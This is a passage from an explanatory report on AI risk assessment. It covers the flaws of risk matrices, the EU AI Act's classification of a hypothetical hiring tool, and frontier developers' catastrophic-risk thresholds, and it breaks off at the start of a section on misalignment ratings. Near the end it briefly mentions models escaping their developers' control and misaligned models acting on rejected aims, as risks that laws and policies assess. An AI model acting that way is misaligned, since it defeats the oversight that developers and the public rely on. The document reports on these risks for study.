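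Cox also found that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the common harms tend to be mild and the severe ones rare. This pattern is familiar because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have scales that run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, with a risk rated low if both values are under 0.5 and medium if only one is. If the two values always add up to 0.75, a hazard with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is medium, and their product is 0.09. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low, but the product is 0.14. Every low risk in this example has a larger product than every medium one, so a manager who tossed a coin would choose the larger risk more often than one who trusted the matrix.

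Cox also worked out when a matrix does agree with the underlying quantities, a result that Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. Better design can therefore prevent some of the reversals, but the categories would still be a poor guide to spending, which is another of Cox's criticisms. Suppose a better speech recogniser would cut the rejection rate for applicants who are not native speakers from 10% to 5%, sparing 100 people a year. Wrongful rejections would still be certain to happen and each would be as bad as before, so Team B's score would stay at 15 and the new recogniser would look like a waste of money on the matrix.

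### How people read the scales

Likelihood scales often consist of words, and people attach very different numbers to them. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such words in medicine. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and the average reading of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European drug labels, "rare" officially means between 0.01% and 0.1%, but laypeople's pooled average reading was 10%, at least 100 times the official frequency.

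Risk forms can make this worse. *Hazard Identification and Risk Prioritization Among Vendors and Visitors*, a study of a market in Indonesia, used the scales of an Australian and New Zealand standard from 2004. Those scales define an unlikely event as one that "could occur at some time" and a possible event as one that "might occur at some time". Two assessors probably couldn't tell these apart reliably. The Warwick matrix defines "likely" as foreseeable under unusual circumstances, nearly the opposite of its everyday meaning.

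Defining probability words with numbers helps if readers see the numbers. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues asked 924 people to read sentences from US intelligence reports and give the range of probabilities they thought the writer meant. They compared each answer with the official range for the probability word in the sentence. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the ranges shared 10 of the 19 percentage points they spanned, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for people who saw the numbers in brackets after each word. A link to a table of definitions and a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word both helped much less. A definition in an appendix to the interview tool's form would probably go unread too.

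People also struggle with the numbers on a matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public answered 18 questions comparing flood risks. In the first experiment, people given a standard matrix got 7.6 right on average, not significantly more than the 7.2 for people given a short paragraph of text.

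In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone that each step on the scales meant a fivefold increase. Some people saw steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the fivefold ones. People with the fivefold labels still scored higher when the researchers left out the questions that could be answered by reading the larger numbers off the axis. Most participants were unfamiliar with risk matrices, so professionals might do better, but even with the fivefold labels people got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong.

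The same labels would greatly change the three teams' results. If each step on the interview tool's form stood for a fivefold increase, Team A's ratings would become 5 × 5 = 25 and Team B's would become 625 × 25 = 15,625. Team B's risk would then be 625 times as large as Team A's, whereas with the ordinary labels it looks less than four times as large.

Colour can mislead people as well. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports in a leaflet that people preferred actions that moved a risk from one coloured zone to another. People who were good with numbers showed this bias most.

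### Why people still use matrices

Talbot (2018), a practitioner replying to Cox, accepts that matrices can produce misleading ratings when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. But Talbot argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, directs attention to the biggest risks, and starts discussions that are "sometimes more useful than the actual rating".

If the three teams compared their scores of 4, 15 and 10, they would probably quickly discover that A was thinking about lawsuits and that B and C had different ideas of "moderate". Without the scores, they might all have agreed that the risk was "significant" without noticing these differences. This benefit depends on teams comparing their scores, so an employer with a single team would see one number and no sign that another team might have chosen differently.

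A matrix can also be good enough for screening. It should be able to separate a webcam that occasionally freezes from the theft of every stored video, so the employer can spend its time properly estimating the harms that remain. Discarding the low-rated risks without checking them is dangerous, because a matrix can rate larger risks lower than smaller ones when frequency and severity are negatively correlated.

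More detailed scales separate risks better but leave assessors less sure of the right category when data are scarce, according to *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health*. The review also says that applying a matrix consistently and openly matters more than which design assessors use. Some researchers in that field avoid matrices altogether because a neat grid can make subjective ratings look scientific. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) likewise argues for replacing matrices with ranges of values and probability distributions.

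Cox and Talbot are closer than they first appear. Cox advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, and Talbot values the discussion in which people explain those judgements. Neither position supports the employer's launch rule, which lets the difference between 14 and 15 decide whether a product goes ahead.

### Combining safety, fairness and privacy

If the person who decides on the launch wants a single rating for the whole tool, the assessor has to combine ratings for different kinds of harm. Some frameworks take the highest rating and others the average, while the Canadian questionnaire adds up points and subtracts some for safeguards.

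Suppose the employer compares its interview tool with a rival product by rating both from 1 to 5 on three kinds of risk. It then takes a weighted average of each product's ratings, with fairness counting for 60% and the other two for 20% each.

| | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Highest | Average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview tool | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Rival product | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

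The interview tool is the riskier product by the highest rating and by the weighted average, but the safer one by the simple average. If safety and privacy split the remaining weight equally, the ranking changes when fairness gets more than half of the total. An employer that sets the weights after seeing the ratings can therefore choose which product ranks as safer.

Averaging the ratings can hide a bad one among good ones, and adding irrelevant categories makes this worse. If the assessor also rated the interview tool 1 for security and 1 for environmental harm, its average would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 without any change to the product. Using the highest rating avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect improvements in other categories. If the employer reduced the privacy rating from 2 to 1, the overall rating would still be 4.

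*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists properties that a good risk metric should have. Its value should not depend on who measures it, and it should improve when the system improves. The three teams' scores lack the first property, and Team B's score also lacks the second, since it stays at 15 after the employer buys a better recogniser. The paper adds that a summary score should account for how people will use the system. Fairness between people doesn't matter for a model that predicts manufacturing defects, but it is central to a hiring tool.

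If every employer chooses its own weights, the scores fit each tool better, but nobody can compare them across systems. Piorkowski and colleagues leave this problem open. They also warn that a summary can hide critical information and that caveats tend to get lost, as when news reports of opinion polls leave out the margin of error. A sensible precaution is to show the separate ratings beside the total, so that a manager can see a high rating, such as the 4 in "1, 4, 2", and ask about it.

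All these rules also work only if a 4 for fairness is as bad as a 4 for privacy, and somebody has to establish that. Occupational safety has a similar problem with sudden injuries and slow illnesses. *A Methodology for Harmonizing Safety and Health Scales in Occupational Risk Assessment* aligns a scale for long-term health with the one for safety, so that both fit the same matrix. For the interview tool, the assessor would have to decide what kind of privacy loss is as bad as losing the chance of a job.

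### Writing anchors

An anchor for likelihood should specify the event, who it happens to, the period it covers and a numerical range. The ranges should have no gaps or overlaps between them, but those in official vocabularies sometimes overlap. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the European Food Safety Authority defines "likely" as 66–90%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as 66–100%, which includes its range for "very likely".

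An anchor for severity should describe what happens to the person. The Australian and New Zealand standard does this well for injuries, with first aid at point 2, medical treatment at point 3 and death at point 5. The interview tool needs equivalents for other harms. The scales below are invented, but their likelihood ranges come from the UK's National Risk Register, as Sutherland and colleagues describe them.

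| Point | Chance that it happens to a qualified applicant in one application | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Has to repeat an answer |
| 2 | 0.2% to under 1% | Is wrongly rejected, but a recruiter reverses the decision within a week |
| 3 | 1% to under 5% | Loses the chance of one job |
| 4 | 5% to under 25% | Loses the chance of several jobs, or strangers obtain the interview video |
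| 5 | 25% or more | Suffers lasting damage to health or can no longer work in the profession |

Teams B and C would now both score the risk at 12. A qualified applicant has a 5.2% chance of wrongful rejection, which rates 4 for likelihood, and losing the chance of one job rates 3 for severity. Team A could no longer enter the employer's legal costs, because the severity scale doesn't cover them. Those costs may still matter to the company, but they need a separate form with a scale in euros.

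With these anchors, people argue about where a harm belongs on the scale when they write the form, before anyone knows which answer would suit the project. The score of 12 is still open to dispute. An applicants' association might put the lost chance of a job at point 4, which would make the score 16.

If the estimate of 5.2% fell to 4.9%, the likelihood rating would drop to 3 and the score to 9, so the assessor should record the estimate as well as the rating. The assessor should also rate the two groups separately, because a single overall score would hide the difference between them. Native speakers, at 4%, would score 9, and the others, at 10%, would score 12.

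Murphy and Matthews think likelihood and impact ratings for AI rely too much on subjective judgement, so they break them down into 64 factors that an assessor can check, such as the number of users or whether anyone has tested for bias. As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each factor that applies. In their example, a system with many users and data that is very sensitive and very valuable gets at least a 4 for the impact of a leak.

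This leaves a better record than a bare "4", since a reviewer can check each factor. But someone still has to decide whether recordings of job interviews are "very sensitive". The rule also gives a large number of users the same weight as the sensitivity of the data, and a harm with more than four relevant factors would exceed the scale's maximum. Murphy and Matthews allow assessors to adjust the results for such reasons. They say the framework still needs testing in real organisations, and that eliminating subjective judgement is neither possible nor desirable.

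### What the numbers can't settle

Suppose the employer can afford one improvement. Clearer questions would cut the rate of wrongful rejection for native speakers from 4% to 2%, sparing 160 people a year. A recogniser trained on more accents would cut the rate for other applicants from 10% to 4%, sparing 120. If every wrongful rejection counts the same, the clearer questions would reduce expected damage more. But other applicants would then be five times as likely as native speakers to be wrongly rejected, whereas the new recogniser would make the rates equal.

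The assessor could account for equality in the loss function by giving extra weight to rejections in the group that fares worse. The recogniser becomes the better choice if each of those rejections counts for at least a third more than the rejection of a native speaker. The assessor can calculate this threshold, but the employer has to judge whether a third more is too much.

Estimates can also look more certain than they are. If the lawyers' 1-in-20 chance of a claim could reasonably be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the expected cost lies between €2,000 and €40,000, and the assessor should report that range. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false precision but consider vague words more dangerous. They mention intelligence analysts who took the phrase "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

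An accurate measurement doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. New York City requires independent auditors to check automated hiring tools for disparate impact, but Piorkowski and colleagues point out that the law sets no specific threshold for passing. Two auditors could agree on the ratio of the groups' selection rates but disagree about whether the employer should use the tool.

Even the most careful drafting may not remove all of this disagreement. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities and found that they still varied widely after assessors had a long time to reflect and learn. They attributed the differences to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews, which people seldom state openly when they fill in a matrix. Teams B and C might therefore still disagree about how bad it is to lose the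 chance of a job, even after each understands exactly what the other means.

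## Assigning a legal risk level: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act avoids much of this disagreement because it assigns risk levels mainly according to what a system is for. Teams A, B and C, which scored the interview tool at 4, 15 and 10, would all have to put it in the same legal class, whatever they thought about the seriousness of losing the chance of a job. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels:

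- Unacceptable risk: Article 5 prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
- High risk: Article 6 covers certain regulated products and a list of uses, such as sorting CVs. These systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements.
- Limited risk: Article 50 requires companies to be open about systems such as chatbots.
- Minimal or no risk: everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

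General-purpose models have separate rules.

### The interview tool, question by question

The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, has to classify it. For the interview tool this is the vendor. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not*, arranged the Act's rules as a series of questions, and two legal experts checked the result. A shortened version gives these answers for an interview tool sold in the EU:

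| Question | Where in the Act | Interview tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system that the Act covers? | Articles 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Does it do anything on the list of prohibited practices? | Article 5 | No, if it scores only the applicant's words |
| Is it a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check under EU product law? | Article 6(1), Annex I | No |
| Is its purpose on the list of high-risk uses? | Article 6(2), Annex III | Yes, evaluating job candidates |
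| Does it qualify for an exemption? | Article 6(3) | No |
| Does it interact directly with people, generate content or recognise emotions? | Article 50 | It probably interacts with people |

Whether the Act prohibits the tool depends on what the tool scores. Article 5 bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) endorse a broad reading of "workplace" that includes virtual spaces. A version of the tool that rated how nervous applicants look would therefore very probably be illegal.

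Scoring words is legally safer, because the draft guidelines treat emotion recognition as based on biometric data when it uses facial expressions or posture, but not when it analyses the tone of typed text. The interview tool's transcripts fall between these examples, because they are text but come from a recorded voice. A vendor that wanted to score them for enthusiasm would have to judge which example was closer.

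The tool's place on the list of high-risk uses is much clearer. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and selection, including the evaluation of candidates. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that scores applicants' spoken or written answers and ranks the applicants to decide who gets an interview. The Commission considers this system high-risk, with no exemption, so two assessors who had read the example would have little to disagree about.

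The Canadian team that assessed Knockri could defend its low ratings partly because an adviser would check every candidate. Under the Act, human review wouldn't change the interview tool's class, which depends on its intended purpose. The tool is high-risk even if a recruiter watches every video, and human oversight is one of the requirements it must meet.

A high-risk system can also have transparency duties. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It is debatable whether an applicant who answers set questions on a webcam is interacting with the tool or only making a recording for it. If a synthetic voice read out the questions, the vendor would also have to mark the audio as artificial.

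### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm. This could have brought back the whole problem of deciding what "significant" means. But the European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines. A system qualifies if it meets at least one of four conditions, and the provider makes no separate judgement about how much harm it could do:

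1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each child would enter.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a report.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grading, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter.
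4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics, such as their ability to do a job. The interview tool therefore profiles every applicant it scores.

Small differences in design can move hiring software from one side of the line to the other:

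| Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Chooses the necessary qualifications itself |
| Confirms that an applicant is on the official register of lawyers | Gives an applicant a risk score based on a background check |
| Looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, using anonymous data | Looks for inconsistencies while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |

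The examples leave some cases open, because the exemption also requires that a system not "materially influence" the decision. Suppose a vendor sells only the interview tool's speech recogniser, for recruiters who prefer to read transcripts. The Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the vendor could argue that transcription is similar. But if the recogniser transcribes "I managed the rota" as "I managed the road", the applicant may lose the job whether a model or a recruiter reads the sentence. Another assessor could reasonably conclude that the transcript materially influences the decision.

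The vendor of the complete tool can't make this argument, because the Commission treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise a company could divide a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts.

The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, and has a commercial interest in claiming it. Before putting the system on the market, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, where prospective buyers can check the claim. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. If someone checks, these safeguards make a self-serving interpretation easier to find than it would be in a company's private risk form.

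### Where practitioners had trouble

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner put their questions into a web-based tool and tested it with 78 people at a company with more than 100,000 employees. The researchers observed 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. Participants classified AI systems from their own work. The systems in the observed group included a robot that takes apart car batteries and software for detecting fights on trains.

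Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about regulated products. To answer it, a person has to know whether any of 20 EU product laws applies to the system and whether that law requires an outside body to check the product. An engineer who understands every part of the system might not know either.

The term "safety component" also caused trouble because the Act defines it differently from some product laws, including the Machinery Regulation. Someone who knows the other definition could misclassify a system without noticing. The draft guidelines specify that only the Act's definition counts, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

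EU legislators have since narrowed the term "safety component" in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that a system which only assists users or optimises performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. This makes many office tools easier to classify, but the assessor must still judge what a failure would do. One participant in the study was classifying software that runs heating and ventilation in buildings, and a breakdown that only made an office stuffy might be dangerous in a hospital ward.

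Several of the observed participants also misread the question on prohibited practices. They considered how somebody could misuse their system instead of its intended use. For example, a participant with the interview tool might have imagined a manager studying the videos for signs of emotion, and wrongly concluded that the tool was illegal.

Participants opened the definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help. Only 9% of those working alone clicked for an expert's contact details, but they rated access to an expert very highly in the questionnaire afterwards. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that people value an expert when they are stuck and don't think about one otherwise. The links to the legal text were the least effective help, which is a reason to doubt that reading the Act more carefully would make assessors agree.

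The study is good evidence about which parts of the classification people find hard, but it can't show how consistently they classify systems, because it did not compare assessors on the same case. The researchers saw some participants misclassify their systems but did not report an error rate, whereas an earlier experiment with a decision tree focused on accuracy. All 67 participants worked for one company and volunteered through its internal channels, so they may have been more interested in the Act than most employees.

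In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified a sample of companies' systems under the draft AI Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators changed the rules before adopting them, so these figures don't describe the current Act.

### Risk management under Article 9

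The provider of a high-risk system must still do much of the risk assessment that the list seemed to make unnecessary. Article 9 requires it to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The vendor of the interview tool must therefore decide what could go wrong, who could be harmed, and how much risk to accept.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, examined how much guidance the Act gives for this. They extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15, mostly by following the Act's division into paragraphs, points and sub-points, and split any of these that contained several duties. Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the requirements into three classes.

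| What the requirement does | Articles 9–15 | Article 9 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses a source of risk specific to AI | 27 (31%) | 0 |
| Requires a process | 40 (46%) | 18 |
| Requires a document | 20 (23%) | 0 |

All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process. The vendor has to set up a risk management system and test its product, but Article 9 doesn't list technical weaknesses to look for. It resembles ISO 31000 and NIST's framework in this, but it is compulsory and specifies health, safety and fundamental rights as the things to protect.

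The raters worked at the same institution and had similar training, so a group that included lawyers might have sorted some requirements differently. Their overall agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest, at 0.61, on which requirements address AI-specific risks.

The other articles are more concrete. Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 sources of risk from them, and several apply to the interview tool. Article 10 requires sufficiently representative data, so the vendor should check how many recordings of the regional accent it used. Article 14 covers automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too much, which could affect a recruiter who sees only the scores. Article 15 covers feedback loops, such as retraining the scoring model on the applicants it let through.

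The model's preference for long answers could still go unnoticed. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but the model would score well if the vendor tested it against the same recruiters' ratings it was trained on. Articles 9 to 15 also don't explicitly mention distribution shift, which happens when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. For example, applicants might start reading out answers written by a chatbot. Article 9 still requires the vendor to consider foreseeable risks of this kind, but the vendor has to think of them itself.

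Referring to fundamental rights doesn't settle which harms to count either. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity, so one assessor could count the humiliation of pleading for a job in front of a machine, while another could decide that the interview is merely unpleasant. The Charter also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as language and social origin, and assessors could disagree about whether a regional accent falls under either.

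Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But only one such standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. The others, including the one on risk management, were still in development.

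### The fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system before first using it. These are mainly public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harms those groups could suffer. They must also plan for human oversight and for what to do if the harms occur.

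A government department that bought the interview tool would have to do this, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though applicants could suffer the same harm in both cases. The employer knows things that the vendor may not, such as how many local applicants have the accent and where the manager has set the pass mark. Unless the employer chooses to do an assessment, it's possible that no one will combine this information with what the vendor knows about the recogniser's errors.

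Where the duty does apply, it directs more attention to particular people than Article 9 does, but it doesn't include a severity scale. So two departments could both write that applicants with the accent may lose the chance of a job, and still disagree about whether that is a reason not to use the tool.

### The position in December 2026

The Commission's draft guidelines could make classification more consistent because they contain many worked examples, the kind of help that study participants used most. Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The Commission invited comments until 23 July. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page still presented the text as a draft in September.

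Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version of its guidelines by the end of the year, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An assessor can use the guidelines' examples to predict how authorities will probably see a system, but a court may later disagree.

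The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The final law, which came into force on 27 July 2026, has the same dates as the provisional agreement:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | February 2025 |
| Most transparency duties under Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
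| Ninth prohibited practice, concerning sexual images made without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the list of uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Under the amended text of *Article 113*, the later dates apply to the sections of the Act that contain Articles 9 and 27. The interview tool's vendor must therefore already comply with the ban on emotion recognition and any transparency duties, but has until December 2027 to meet the risk management requirements. An employer that buys the tool before then can't assume that anyone has done the assessment that Article 9 will require.

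### Predictability, and what the list misses

A fixed list lets a company know which rules it faces before it builds anything. The vendor of the interview tool can find "evaluate candidates" in Annex III at the planning stage and budget for the extra work. The risk class is also the same in every EU country and doesn't depend on whether the vendor's assessor used to work with medical devices or in personnel.

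However, the Act's high-risk list sometimes treats systems differently even though they could do the same harm. The European Commission considers software high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to job seekers. If job seekers use similar software to rank vacancies themselves, it falls outside the list, because they control its use and no employer is involved. In both cases, the software could steer women towards worse-paid jobs.

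Credit scoring has a similar gap. A system that assesses a person for a personal loan is high-risk, but under the draft guidelines, a system that assesses an owner backing a company's loan is not, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner could still suffer personally from a wrong assessment.

The list can also be too broad, because it groups together uses that could cause very different amounts of harm. Software that scores applicants for a two-week summer job is in the same class as software that decides who becomes an airline pilot. The vendor of the summer-job software can account for the lower stakes in its risk management, but the software stays in that class unless it meets one of the four conditions for an exemption.

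Classification by purpose also depends on how the provider describes its product. If the vendor sold the interview tool only as a way for job seekers to practise, it could argue convincingly that the tool was not high-risk. An employer that then used the tool to reject people would take on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it had changed the tool's purpose to a high-risk one. The employer may not know this rule, though, and a rejected applicant may not know how the vendor advertised the tool.

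A general test that counted any system with a significant risk of harm as high-risk would cover the job seeker's software and the company owner's credit check without an amendment to the list. But Teams A, B and C would have the same argument again, this time with legal penalties attached. For hiring, the list seems the better choice, since almost any tool that selects applicants can keep somebody from getting a job, and the Commission's examples settle most ordinary cases.

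The case for a list is weaker for new uses. Annex III is exhaustive, and the Commission can add to it only through a formal procedure and under certain conditions. Case-by-case judgement can only lower a system's risk level. A provider can argue that a listed system performs a harmless task, but an assessor who finds a serious danger in an unlisted system has no equivalent way to classify it as high-risk.

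## Assessing a model whose uses are not yet known

The AI Act can classify the interview tool because the vendor knows what the tool is for. But instead of building its own scoring model, the vendor could pay for access to a general-purpose model, which customers can put to many uses, and instruct it to mark transcripts. The developer of that model may not know what the tool is for. Other customers might use the same model to write a wedding speech or check a hospital's invoices. The developer has to assess the model before any of these customers start using it.

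Most of the steps described so far require the assessor to know how the system will be used. An assessor who doesn't know who will encounter a system can't list the people it could harm. Severity is just as hard to rate, because a misread sentence does little harm in a wedding speech but may lose an applicant a job. Likelihood depends on how many employers choose the model for hiring, and how a wrongful rejection would happen depends on a pass mark that nobody has set yet. Half of Johnson and Heidari's students had the same difficulty with a chatbot that could play any conversation partner.

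However many uses the developer assesses, customers will think of others. So the companies with the most capable models mostly start from harms rather than uses. They choose a few harms that would be terrible whatever the model was for, and assess whether the model could help cause them. This limits the work, but it leaves out all less severe harms, including those the interview tool does to applicants.

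### How bad is catastrophic?

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models that the governor signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for the severity of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does too. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, deliberately doesn't. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company handles legal definitions such as California's in separate documents.

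| Document | Term | How bad the harm must be |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
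| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", for example; no general figure |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Severe harm | No figure |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, July 2025 | Systemic risk | Large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society; no death toll |

Suppose a model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed 200 people. The death toll would be four times California's threshold but well below OpenAI's. OpenAI's threshold for financial damage is more than a hundred times California's.

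SB 53's lower casualty threshold doesn't make it broader in every respect. It counts only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The casualties must also come from one incident, so 500 separate deaths from a chatbot's bad medical advice would not meet the threshold of 50.

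Anthropic does give a comparison for one kind of harm. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. That gives some sense of scale, but it doesn't help someone assessing the risk of an attack on a power grid.

None of the definitions with figures would cover hiring. If 2,000 employers the size of the one in the earlier example used the same faulty model, and each wrongly rejected 520 people a year, about a million people a year would lose the chance of a job, but nobody would die and no property would be damaged. The EU's definition is the only one in the table that gives an assessor much basis for counting this harm, because discrimination on that scale affects fundamental rights. But the Code of Practice names four other risks that developers must consider (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks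 and harmful manipulation), and it leaves developers to set and justify their own criteria for an acceptable level of risk.

### From a harm to a test score

No one can test whether a model will cause a pandemic. A developer can test what the model is able to do, so it has to translate the harm into a capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described the method in a passage quoted by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*: analyse the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then find the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons shows how the translation might go:

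1. The harm is an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.
2. One path to it is a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, that sets out to design and release a new agent.
3. The main barrier today is expertise, which perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have.
4. The model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for one of those specialists.
5. The developer chooses tests of this ability, and decides what result would count.

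Every step involves a judgement, and another assessor might worry more about a path on which the team doesn't need a world-class specialist. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, raises this objection to Anthropic's latest wording (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). He thinks replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

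Anthropic has a threshold called CB-2 and a lower one, CB-1, which concerns help for someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. When the company tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, 13 of 16 participants in one exercise said they couldn't have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

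Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion. Without a stated threshold, a second assessor could give more weight to the 15 days than to the 3 out of 10 and reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

A numerical threshold can be just as contentious. Anthropic has one for models that automate AI research, because they could make every other danger arrive sooner. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, so the doubled rate is 81-fold a year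 (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The baseline is the rate of progress without much help from AI, which nobody can observe any longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reported no sustained doubling of that rate that the company could attribute to AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was less sure about the models Anthropic had in July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

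According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. He objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate and the threshold aren't directly comparable, because faster research doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. But because the estimate is so close to 2 and its range is so wide, much depends on how an assessor converts faster research into faster progress. Later in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

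Anthropic once hoped to rely more on thresholds. Its first policy set required safeguards for each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy instead calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment looks like.

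### What "low" means

The thresholds feed into an overall verdict, which Anthropic expresses in a word or two. For Mythos 5.2, it kept its rating of "low" for catastrophic risk from misalignment, meaning roughly that the model acts on aims its developer would reject. The rating has a short history:

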